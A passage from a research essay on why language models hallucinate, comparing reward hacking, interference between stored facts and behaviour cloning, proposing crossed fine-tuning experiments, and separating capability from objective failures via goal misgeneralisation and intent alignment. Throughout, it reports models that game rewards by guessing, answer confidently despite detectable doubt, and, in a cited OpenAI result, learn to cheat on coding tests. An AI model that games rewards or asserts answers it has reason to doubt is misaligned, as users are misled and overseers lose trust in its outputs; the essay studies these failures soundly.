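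3. Test every copy at this point.
4. Continue with reinforcement learning on a separate set of questions, the same for all four. In each pair, one copy gets 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. The other also loses 1 point for an error.
5. Test every copy again, and count correct answers, errors and abstentions.

The facts have to come from SFT because reinforcement learning alone is bad at teaching them. In *From Memorization to Absorption*, Hou, An and colleagues (2026) tried to teach Qwen3-4B facts it had never seen. With GRPO, which compares each attempt with its group's average, the model averaged 1.8% on questions about those facts, below the 4.3% it scored before this training. When no attempt is correct, the model can't learn from the reward. A version of GRPO that inserted a correct answer among the attempts reached 35.1%.

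The table gives invented error rates, in percent, for three cases where only one cause acts. In each pair, the first number is for name-like places and the second is for random identifiers. Suppose the original model is wrong on 0% of the known questions, 40% of those it never knew and 30% of the unanswerable ones, and declines the rest.

| Only cause | Questions | After SFT | Errors free | Errors penalised |
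|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Known | 2 / 2 | 2 / 2 | 2 / 2 |
| | Never known | 40 / 40 | 80 / 80 | 20 / 20 |
| | Unanswerable | 30 / 30 | 50 / 50 | 10 / 10 |
| Overlap between facts | Known | 17 / 2 | 17 / 2 | 7 / 2 |
| | Never known | 40 / 40 | 40 / 40 | 20 / 20 |
| | Unanswerable | 30 / 30 | 30 / 30 | 10 / 10 |
| Behaviour cloning | Known | 2 / 2 | 2 / 2 | 2 / 2 |
| | Never known | 80 / 80 | 80 / 80 | 20 / 20 |
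| | Unanswerable | 70 / 70 | 70 / 70 | 10 / 10 |

If reward hacking is a cause, errors should rise between the end of SFT and the end of training that doesn't penalise them, mainly on questions the model never knew. If overlap between facts is a cause, error rates on the known questions should differ between name-like places and identifiers. If behaviour cloning is a cause, errors on the other two sets should already have risen by the end of SFT. Without the test after SFT, reward hacking and behaviour cloning would be hard to tell apart, because penalising errors lowers the error rate in both cases.

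Comparing the four copies cannot isolate the effect of overlap between behaviours, because a guessing habit that spreads from scored questions to unscored ones would look much like a shared feature. A researcher could add a copy whose reward has nothing to do with factual answers, such as a reward for passing flawed coding tests, and see whether that copy starts inventing facts. If it did, the researcher would still have to block the suspected feature during training to show that the feature produced the effect.

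#### What an interaction would mean

Two changes interact when the effect of one depends on the other. In the invented numbers for overlap between facts, name-like places raise error on known questions by 15 points when errors are not penalized, but by only 5 when each error loses a point. The interaction is 15 − 5 = 10 points.

A simple explanation is that training on name-like places made the model lose 15% of the known facts under both rewards, and the penalty taught it to decline to answer on two thirds of those. Overlap therefore removed the knowledge, and the reward determined how often the missing knowledge led to an error. A share of correct answers 15 points lower for name-like places under both rewards would confirm this.

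An interaction in the share of correct answers would be more surprising. If SFT on name-like places lowered accuracy by 15 points under one reward and 3 under the other, the reward would have changed how well the model recalls old facts. An interaction on the unanswerable questions could instead mean that SFT on name-like places taught the model to guess about anything resembling a place, and that a reward that doesn't penalize errors then strengthened the habit.

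Detecting an interaction takes more data than detecting the average effect of either change. If the four conditions are equally noisy, the interaction's standard error is twice as large, so an interaction of the same size needs four times as many observations. Each condition also needs several training runs, because runs with identical settings can end up with different error rates, and adding test questions does not reduce that variation.

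### The closest existing experiment

In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) varied the training data and the score for declining in separate runs. They trained Qwen2.5 7B to answer multi-step questions by searching Wikipedia. Some copies first went through SFT on 5,000 searches by a stronger model, and others went straight to reinforcement learning. A correct answer earned 1 and an error 0. In the table, errors are the remainder after correct and declined answers.

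| Change in reinforcement learning | SFT first? | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declining earns 0 | Yes | 55.2% | 43.6% | 1.2% |
| Declining earns 0.2 | Yes | 48.8% | 27.3% | 23.9% |
| 30% of training questions unanswerable | Yes | 55.7% | 42.5% | 1.8% |
| Declining earns 0 | No | 49.3% | 49.0% | 1.7% |
| Declining earns 0.2 | No | 0.0% | 7.9% | 92.1% |
| 30% of training questions unanswerable | No | 30.5% | 17.3% | 52.2% |

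Rewarding models for declining had very different effects depending on whether SFT came first. Without SFT, even a score of 0.05 for declining made the copies decline 99.9% of the time. When declining earns 0.2, guessing has a higher expected score if the chance of being right is above 20%. The copies without SFT could have learned to exceed that, since they were right 49% of the time when declining earned nothing. They presumably failed so often at the start that they learned to decline before they learned to search.

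In the crossed experiment, a copy that lost known facts during SFT would begin reinforcement learning with a lower success rate, which could make it decline to answer more often under the same reward. The separate questions used for reinforcement learning should therefore be ones that all four copies answer about equally well after SFT.

Zhang and colleagues did not combine the changes in data and reward, and they did not track facts the model knew before training. Their results show that a reward's effect depends on earlier training but cannot separate reward hacking from overlap between facts.

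### Supervised and reinforcement learning on the same facts

Training one copy of a model with SFT and another with reinforcement learning on the same facts might isolate the effect of the reward. Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Beyond Reasoning*, using short factual questions that the model answered from memory. They kept facts in the training data out of the test questions. They also tried DPO and rejection fine-tuning, in which the model repeatedly samples answers and learns to imitate the correct ones. The table gives accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries.

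| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30.2% | 22.8% | 21.4% |
| SFT | 29.5% | 25.4% | 23.7% |
| DPO | 30.5% | 23.1% | 22.9% |
| Rejection fine-tuning | 36.7% | 25.3% | 27.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 46.4% | 36.9% | 34.1% |

Reinforcement learning made the models recall more, even though the reward, 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, should encourage guessing. Most of the gain came from facts that the models had already stored but rarely produced. If a model had given the right answer in 9 to 16 of 128 attempts before training, that answer became its standard answer about 52% of the time. With 256 attempts per question, the trained and untrained versions found nearly the same number of correct answers.

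This does not contradict the reward-hacking explanation, because Yang and colleagues did not score abstentions. The same reward could improve recall of partly learned facts and also replace "I don't know" with guesses about facts the model never learned. It does show that a model's total error rate is a poor test, because better recall lowers it while guessing raises it. Questions about facts the model learned therefore need to be scored separately from questions about facts it never learned.

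It is also hard to sort questions by whether the model knows the answer. On Natural Questions, reinforcement learning recovered 6% to 13% of the answers that had never appeared in 128 attempts, so the model already knew some facts it had seemed not to know. Facts that arose after the model's training data ended are a safer choice for the never-known set. Hou and colleagues drew many of their new facts from wiki pages that recent.

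#### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

Several studies find that reinforcement learning preserves old abilities better than SFT does. *Learning without Overwriting* (2026) cites work that attributes the difference to greater interference between successive tasks under SFT. This explanation might suggest that only SFT causes interference and that any errors after reinforcement learning must come from the reward.

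The two methods also differ in their data, so that conclusion would be premature. SFT usually imitates text from elsewhere, while reinforcement learning uses the model's own attempts, which are already probable under the model and so tend to require smaller changes. Reinforcement learning also lowers the probability of failed attempts, which SFT does not do. *RL's Razor* (2025) tested the role of the data by building an ideal set of SFT examples, and SFT on those examples preserved more old knowledge than reinforcement learning did. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) found that SFT generalises as well as reinforcement learning if it has enough data from a suitable source.

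In a small simulation in *Retaining by Doing* (2025), reinforcement learning forgot less than SFT when the model's initial distribution had several peaks, which is probably closer to a real language model. SFT forgot less only when the distribution had a single peak. The paper explains why the mathematics would suggest that SFT forgets less. SFT minimises a form of Kullback–Leibler divergence that favours covering every likely answer, while reinforcement learning minimises the reverse form, which favours settling on one.

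Reinforcement learning also causes forgetting. In *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (2026), a model trained with GRPO solved about 500 test problems at some point during training, but at a given time it got roughly 190 of them wrong. Reviewing old problems reduced that number to about 155. Interference could cause such losses even though a reward drove the training. Comparing two rewards within reinforcement learning, starting from the same checkpoint, therefore isolates the effect of the reward better than comparing reinforcement learning with SFT.

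### Evidence that fits more than one cause

In RLHF, developers often penalise a model for drifting from its SFT version. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, report that such penalties can substantially reduce reward hacking but also restrict what the model can learn. Kaplan and colleagues used self-distillation to prevent most of the forgetting in their experiment. This method also penalises divergence from an earlier version of the model, and they note the connection to RLHF.

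A worked example shows why the same penalty helps in both cases. Suppose the original model gives "Italy" a probability of 0.90 for Milan, "Greece" 0.02 and all other answers 0.08. After interference, these become 0.40, 0.50 and 0.10. The divergence from the original is

0.90 ln(0.90/0.40) + 0.02 ln(0.02/0.50) + 0.08 ln(0.08/0.10) ≈ 0.65.

Now suppose that, for an unknown birthday, the original model declines with probability 0.7, and a reward for guessing reduces this to 0.1. The divergence is

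0.7 ln(0.7/0.1) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.9) ≈ 1.03.

If hallucination falls after a developer adds a drift penalty, the cause could have been the reward, interference or a habit of guessing. The penalty depends only on how far fine-tuning moves the model's probabilities, so it discourages changes from any of these causes.

The amount of drift does not identify the cause either. In *RL's Razor*, divergence from the original model on the new task predicted forgetting equally well for SFT and reinforcement learning. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the fit as R² = 0.96, so divergence accounted for nearly all the variation in forgetting. In a small experiment with a different measure of drift, *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) found no such simple relation. One model trained with SFT and another that learned from a teacher's feedback on its own outputs had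 almost identical drift (0.01093 and 0.01092), but the first retained 83% of its earlier performance and the second retained 95%.

A more selective penalty could help separate the causes. Miao and colleagues found that answers that exploited the reward were outliers in their reward model's internal representations, and they penalised only those outliers. If such a penalty reduced guesses about unknown birthdays but the model still said that Milan is in Greece, the two errors would probably have different causes. The opposite test would penalise drift only on questions that the model already answers correctly. That should preserve the correct answer about Milan but do little to discourage guesses about birthdays.

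Finding the correct answer in a model's activations is similarly ambiguous evidence. If a probe finds "Italy" in the activations of a model that answers "Greece", the reward may never have taught the model to use the stored fact. Or interference may have damaged the route from the fact to the answer without erasing the fact, a possibility that Kaplan and colleagues raise. To tell these causes apart with a probe, researchers would have to apply it before and after each training stage and then test whether the signal it reads affects the answer.

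Comparing error rates in the base model and the finished chatbot cannot separate the causes. SFT may teach the model to answer everything and also overwrite old facts, and the later stages may reward guesses or strengthen a feature that encourages them. Naboulsi found that most of the rise in fabricated citations came with SFT, but even that doesn't show whether cloning or entanglement was responsible.

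### Controls

*Answer length and number of claims.* A model that makes more claims per answer will seem to hallucinate more, even if each claim is just as reliable. Matching answers by length is not enough to correct for this. Naboulsi's prompt for a thorough answer of several paragraphs produced citations in 70.2% of answers, with an average of 0.97 citations per answer. The prompt that requested citations produced them in 66.6% of answers, but averaged 1.48 per answer. Studies should report errors per claim as well as per answer.

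*Abstention rate.* A model can make fewer errors by answering less often. In *Stick to What You Know*, a cautious method called Recall Rewrite scored high on factuality but also refused often, especially when asked for biographies of obscure people. The paper warns against taking the scores as evidence of better factual writing at equal coverage. Combined scores can also hide this trade-off. Zhang and colleagues use the harmonic mean of accuracy over all questions and accuracy over answered ones. With SFT first, raising the score for declining from 0 to 0.4 hardly changed this mean (from 0.556 to 0.561), although errors fell from 43.6% to 19.3% and correct answers from 55.2% to 46.9%.

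A fine-tuned model may fail a question because it has learned to reply in a different format. *InstructReplay* (2026) cites evidence that forgetting after fine-tuning often reflects such a shift rather than a lost ability. Researchers can check this by asking the question again in the original format, with a few examples. They also need a copy of the model trained in the new format only on facts it already knew, to subtract the format's effect from the apparent loss.

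*Task difficulty.* Two questions may both count as known even if the model answers one correctly in all 128 attempts and the other in only 70. Interference will probably damage the second first, because the model prefers the right answer by a smaller margin. Every copy should therefore be tested on the same questions, with the known ones grouped by how often the original model answered them correctly. The never-known and unanswerable sets should use similarly familiar names, since a familiar name may itself encourage an answer.

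A probe that detects errors on one set of questions may have learned only their subject or wording. For example, Naboulsi's general truth probe did not carry over to citations. To be convincing, a probe should work on a kind of question absent from its training data, and do better there than a probe that predicts question difficulty.

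## Failures of capability and failures of objective

An error is a capability failure if the model could not have done better, and an objective failure if it could have but training gave it a different aim. Research on AI alignment uses this distinction to separate systems that do badly at what people want from those that pursue a different goal competently. Knowing what caused a hallucination is not enough to tell whether the model could have avoided it.

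### Trying and succeeding

In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), the researcher Paul Christiano calls an AI aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. In a 2021 interview with AXRP, a podcast on AI risk, he called this property intent alignment. He compares such an AI to a human assistant who tries hard but may misunderstand an instruction or lack an important fact. Teaching the assistant more would improve the work but would not make the assistant more aligned. An AI that buys apples because it wrongly thinks its owner prefers them to oranges is still aligned.

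By this standard, a chatbot may be fully aligned even if it repeats a misprinted birthday from its training text. But it isn't fully aligned if it has no information about the birthday and gives a date because giving a date scores well, unless the user asked for a guess.

Nobody can directly observe a neural network's motives. Christiano admits that it is unclear how to apply the idea to an AI, and he warns against equating a system's incentives with its training objective. For example, evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness, but people do not generally aim to maximise it. For reward hacking, this means that a reward that favours guesses is not enough to show that the trained model aims to guess.

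Later work relied more on behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), by Langosco and others, describes agents that keep their capabilities in a new situation but pursue the wrong goal, such as a robot that avoids every obstacle on its way to the wrong place. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by Shah, Varma and colleagues, demonstrates this with an agent that earned points for visiting coloured spheres in the right order. During training, an expert bot visited the spheres correctly and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers substituted a bot that took a wrong order, the agent followed it and kept losing points. It still moved skilfully around the obstacles, so it had kept its capabilities. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck in one place, which was a capability failure.

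### Flawed rewards and sound ones

The reward in the sphere experiment was correct throughout, but during training, following the bot also meant visiting the spheres in order. This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which a model learns the wrong goal from a sound training signal, whereas in reward hacking the signal itself is flawed.

Goal misgeneralisation doesn't require a reward. Shah and colleagues gave the language model Gopher ten examples of evaluating expressions such as *x* + *y* − 3 by asking the user for the unknown values. Every example had exactly two unknowns. When the expression was 6 + 2, the model asked what 6 was before answering.

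SFT could produce confident errors in the same way. If the network already has the information to answer every training question, the examples fit both "report what you know" and "always answer", and these objectives lead to different behaviour only on questions where it lacks the information. But if some examples contain answers that the network lacks the information to give, as in behaviour cloning, the training signal is also flawed.

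*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that both faults can occur together, as they probably did in the experiment by Shi and colleagues on solvable mathematics problems. Rewarding correct answers was right for problems the model could solve, and its later attempts to answer unanswerable problems were a bad generalisation. For problems it could not solve, the reward itself was wrong, because an honest "I don't know" scored the same as a wrong answer.

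Developers can correct a flawed reward by changing the score, but correcting goal misgeneralisation takes more varied training. In another environment built by Shah and colleagues, an agent gained points for collecting apples and lost them when monsters caught it, and it could collect shields for protection. Agents trained on 25-step episodes, when monsters were almost always present, went on collecting shields after the monsters had gone. Training on 100-step episodes fixed this without a change to the reward. The equivalent for a chatbot would be to add training questions that it cannot answer, but this works only if the score already favours declining them.

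### Could the model have done better?

Shah and colleagues call a model capable of a task in a given setting if developers can tune it to do the task well there much faster than they could teach it from scratch. Tuning can mean improving the prompt or fine-tuning on a little data. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a model is capable of the intended task in this sense, but its untuned behaviour amounts to doing some other task well. They call this definition provisional, and it does not depend on whether the network has desires.

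Successful tuning is good evidence of capability if the tuning data did not contain the missing fact, though one right answer among many attempts may be luck. Testing whether a model can abstain requires more care, because a prompt can make almost any model decline every question. The useful ability is to decline mainly the questions it would get wrong.

If tuning fails, the model may still have the knowledge. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, tested this on three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They asked about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, sampled 1,000 answers to each, and added the correct answer if it was missing. They then scored a model's knowledge of each question as

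K = correctly ranked pairs / all pairs of one correct and one wrong answer.

One ranking used the model's output, either the probability it assigned to each answer or its judgement of whether the answer was true. The other ranking used a probe on the model's activations.

One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" only 0.012. There were two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. Ranking by probability ordered three pairs correctly, for a K of 0.375, while the probe ordered all eight correctly.

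On average, the probe's K was 40% higher than the best output-based ranking's, with a gap of 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it in 1,000 attempts. A researcher who relied on repeated sampling would have wrongly concluded that the model had no information about those answers.

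Some of these cases could be luck. With six candidates, as in the Volvo example, random scores would put both correct answers on top one time in 15. Ranking a supplied answer is also easier than producing it. The hidden answers were also hard to use. Choosing the answer that the probe scored highest among the 1,000 samples raised average accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy reached 32.0% when the researchers ensured that the correct answer was among the candidates. The activations therefore seem to hold more information than the output, but nobody has shown that quick tuning would bring it into the output.

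### Two questions about a wrong answer

When a model hallucinates, we can ask whether it could have answered correctly and whether it could have refrained from asserting an answer. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) classifies errors by content. It calls an error a confabulation if the model gets the answer wrong however the question is asked, and a semantic illusion if the same model can answer an equivalent question correctly without further training. A finite set of prompts can show that an error is a semantic illusion but can never fully rule one out, because an untried prompt might elicit the correct answer. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) addresses the decision to assert, objecting that scoring by correctness alone treats a confident error the same as a suitably hedged one.

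The table applies both questions to four cases. "Doubt detected" means the model's activations distinguish the question from those it can answer, in a form the model can use.

| Case | Could it have given the right answer? | Could it have declined for good reason? | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact absent, doubt undetected | No | No | Capability |
| Fact absent, doubt detected, answer given anyway | No | Yes | Capability for the content, objective for the assertion |
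| Fact stored, recall damaged | Perhaps, with a cue or time to think | Only if the damage leaves a sign of doubt | Mainly capability |
| Fact retrievable, something else said | Yes | It had no need to | Objective, if the wrong answer serves another aim |

Detecting doubt with a probe is not enough to place an error in the second row, because the model may not be able to use that signal. Selective abstention after a change in incentive is better evidence. Wei and colleagues' Llama model began to abstain selectively once abstentions scored higher than errors. It could therefore recognize many of the questions it was likely to get wrong, but had answered them anyway under the accuracy reward.

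### Facts that are stored but hard to recall

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) estimated how many errors come from failed recall. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A model counted as having encoded a fact if it could supply the missing name or date after reading the original passage up to that point, in either of two formats. It counted as knowing the fact only if it answered four separate questions correctly, two of them in reverse. For example, if the passage says that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, a reverse question would be "Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?"

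GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. The strongest models failed to recall 26% to 34% of the facts without a chain of thought and 11% to 12% with one. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of facts from popular pages and 94.5% of facts from rarely visited ones. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 84.6% of those from popular pages and 63.3% of those from rarely visited ones.

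Part of this gap arises because the test for knowing a fact is stricter than the test for encoding it, which makes recall look worse. If a model had an independent 90% chance of passing each question, it would pass at least one of two (the encoding test) in 99% of cases and all four (the knowledge test) in only 66%. Those rates are close to the reported ones, even though the calculation assumes no difference between storage and recall. The calculation exaggerates the effect, because a model that fails one phrasing will probably fail another.

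The multiple-choice results are harder to explain this way. The models produced the correct answer less often for reverse questions than for direct ones, but recognised it about as well or better. A chain of thought also helped mainly with encoded facts. In reasoning models, it recovered 40% to 65% of the encoded facts they had failed to recall directly, compared with 5% to 20% of the facts that were not encoded. These facts take only one step to state, so the models probably used the extra text to recall the answer rather than deduce it.

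*On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) argues that many factual errors happen at the first token of the answer, since a model given the correct first token can often complete the rest. That token also rules out most wrong answers, so part of the gain may come from easier guessing. But when Ruscio and Thompson edited activations to produce the right first token, most of the complete answers were still wrong.

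Whether failed recall counts as a capability failure depends on the setting. A model that needs a chain of thought to recall a date cannot do better when the user has switched reasoning off. If reasoning is available and the model answers without using it, the failure may come from training that favoured quick answers. Calderon and colleagues do not measure whether the models should have declined, because they exclude unattempted answers when grading each question.

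### Known facts and wrong answers

Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, studied errors on facts that a model could readily produce. They sampled six answers to each question from Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. They counted a fact as known if all six answers were right and unknown if none were, and excluded the rest. They then asked about the known facts again under four different prompts.

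Between 4% and 24% of the answers about known facts became wrong. The rate was highest when the prompt contained three false answers to other questions. But even when told to be factual and precise, the models got 4% to 12% of the known facts wrong. Under that prompt, Llama changed its answer for Greenland's national animal from the polar bear to the Arctic fox.

Adding an instruction to be factual regardless of any problems in the text then corrected 9% to 51% of the errors on known facts, depending on the model and prompt, but only 0.8% to 3.2% of the errors on unknown facts. Sorting errors by whether the model knows the fact therefore helps predict which ones a prompt can fix. The result is weaker evidence that the model had the wrong objective, because a nearly identical instruction had caused some of the errors that this one corrected. Any small change in wording might restore an answer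 that the model usually gets right.

These errors are objective failures in Shah and colleagues' sense only if the wrong answers also serve some other goal. Continuing a list of false answers meets that condition, because the model is completing the pattern in the prompt. Changing an answer from the polar bear to the Arctic fox when asked to be factual looks more like instability. These were also base models, so post-training could not have caused their errors.

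A model can give a wrong answer with high confidence even when it knows the right one. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025), by Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, found that between 10% and 40% of the errors on known facts exceeded the confidence threshold that best separated wrong answers from right ones. Many of these high-confidence errors recurred under two different prompts. For Mistral on trivia questions, the two sets of errors overlapped by 28%, compared with 5% for random sets of errors of the same size, so noise alone cannot explain them.

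Post-training made low confidence a less reliable sign of error. About 20% of the base Mistral's errors had a probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the instruction-tuned version's errors had a probability of at least 0.9. Making the model abstain when its confidence is low would miss these errors, even though the model had the right answer available.

### Where the proposed causes belong

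Reward hacking should mainly cause failures of objective, in which the model can judge that it should decline but answers anyway. The same training may also damage that judgement. A reward that scores errors and abstentions the same gives the model no incentive to distinguish questions it can answer from those it cannot, and calibration tends to worsen after preference training. A failure of objective could then become a failure of capability, and correcting the reward would not immediately restore the model's judgement.

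Interference is an unintended loss of ability. When Kaplan and colleagues trained a model on invented places, the loss function had no term favouring wrong answers about Milan. Calderon and colleagues cite that work as a possible explanation for why models store facts they do not state. Some of the damage may be easy to reverse, since Dang and colleagues restored much of the lost accuracy by training on known facts at the end. By Shah and colleagues' test, a model that recovers so quickly had kept the capability. Its errors still do not fit the definition of an objective failure, because placing Milan in Greece serves no recognisable goal. They are more like the errors of the agent that got stuck when its view was upside down.

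Behavioural features that hallucination shares with other traits are hard to classify as causing either failures of capability or failures of objective. If fine-tuning weakens the feature that marks a name as unfamiliar, the model loses the ability to detect its own ignorance. If fine-tuning strengthens a general tendency to satisfy requests, the model may still detect its ignorance and answer anyway. In OpenAI's experiment, training models to cheat on code also increased hallucination, although the training did not reward hallucination. On factual questions, this looks like goal misgeneralisation, but it began with a flawed reward for code.

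### Alignment problem or knowledge limit?

In *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander attributes ordinary hallucinations to a failure of objective. He compares a model to a pupil in an exam where a wrong answer scores no lower than a blank, so the pupil gains by guessing on multiple-choice questions. In principle the pupil would also gain by inventing an essay about the history of the cotton gin, but most people would be too embarrassed. Alexander argues that a model has no such shame and, after guessing the next token throughout training, keeps guessing in ordinary use. He concludes that "this is a story about alignment", because training rewards something other than useful advice.

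He first planned to call such answers lies, because researchers had found that features related to deception were active while models hallucinated. Friends talked him out of it, arguing that the model has no better answer and is giving its real best guess. In the table above, this is the case where the model lacks the fact, detects its own doubt and answers anyway.

A commenter on Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, replied that training does penalise wrong guesses. This is correct for pretraining. Suppose a birthday is equally likely to be any of 365 dates. A network that spreads its probability evenly has a cross-entropy loss of ln 365, or about 5.9, while one that puts 0.9 on a single date and spreads the rest evenly has an expected loss of about 8.2. Pretraining therefore discourages false certainty. Alexander's argument works better for later training with a pass-or-fail score, under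 which Kalai and colleagues showed that guessing always has a higher expected score than abstaining. Alexander credits post-training with reducing hallucinations, but it can also increase them, as the accuracy reward did in Wei and colleagues' models.

Another commenter doubted that a difference in activations shows that a model "knows" it is making something up. Human brain activity can also differ between true and false memories when the person is equally sure of both. The evidence from deception probes is also mixed, because the probe Wen and colleagues tested did little better than guessing on errors that followed RLHF. Alexander's conclusion can hold even if the model isn't deceiving anyone, provided that the model has a usable sign of doubt.

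The distinction between capability and objective does not depend on whether a model thinks. Other commenters objected to describing a language model as knowing anything, saying that it only matches patterns or outputs a probable next token. Even if they are right, an engineer can observe that a model gives the right date under one prompt and a wrong one under another, and can test whether a different reward changes how often it declines to answer.

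People also disagree about the word "alignment". A commenter on another blog, Thing of Things, objected to calling every departure from ideal behaviour misalignment, because the concept was meant to describe a new risk of machines behaving as if hostile. Christiano's definition requires more than a flawed reward, though it does not require hostility. *Shameless Guesses* moves rather quickly from what training rewards to what the model is trying to do, the step Christiano warned about. *Worth Reading* (2026), a post on the networking blog ipSpace, agrees with Alexander but holds AI companies responsible, because a model that often says "I don't know" is bad for business.

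On the opposing view, hallucinations come mostly from gaps in knowledge. *Why Does ChatGPT Fall Short in Providing Truthful Answers?* (2023) attributed only 6 of 46 factual errors to failed recall and the rest to facts the model had not memorised. Scale reduces these gaps. Calderon and colleagues found that encoding failures fell from 85% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 23% in the largest, and that recall failures accounted for more than 70% of the remaining errors in GPT-5.2. The 2023 figure is therefore weak evidence about the strongest current models.

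Wikipedia covers relatively prominent subjects, so evidence from it is not enough to conclude that models rarely lack facts. A private person's birthday, for example, may appear nowhere in the training text. But the knowledge-limit view does not explain why the model failed to abstain. Alexander's account explains this only for errors where the model had some usable sign of its ignorance.

### What the classification changes about the remedy

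If the model lacks a fact, more pretraining data or a search tool can supply it, but a prompt will hardly help. If the model can detect its own uncertainty, developers can reduce errors without adding knowledge by giving abstention a better score.

The same change can fail badly if the model cannot detect when it is likely to be wrong. Suppose that a model would answer 60 of 100 questions correctly and has no signal that separates them from the other 40. If a right answer earns 1 point, an error loses 3 and an abstention earns 0, answering everything scores 60 − 120 = −60 and declining everything scores 0. Training would therefore push the model to decline everything, including the 60 questions it would have answered correctly. If it could recognise 30 of its 40 likely errors, it could decline those, answer the other 70 questions and score 60 − 30 = 30. A model without such a signal needs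 to learn to judge its own knowledge before a penalty for errors can help much.

When the model has stored a fact, abstaining is safer than answering wrongly but wastes what the model has learned. A chain of thought may recover the fact, and methods that limit interference, such as self-distillation, may keep the model from losing access to it. If the model readily produces the fact under other prompts, a developer can remove misleading context or train the model to give the same answer under varied prompts.

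Reasoning before every answer would take a lot of computation, although Calderon and colleagues found that the strongest models could recall 10% to 20% of the facts only by reasoning. To reason only when needed, a model must detect when direct recall is likely to fail, which is much the same judgement as deciding when to abstain.
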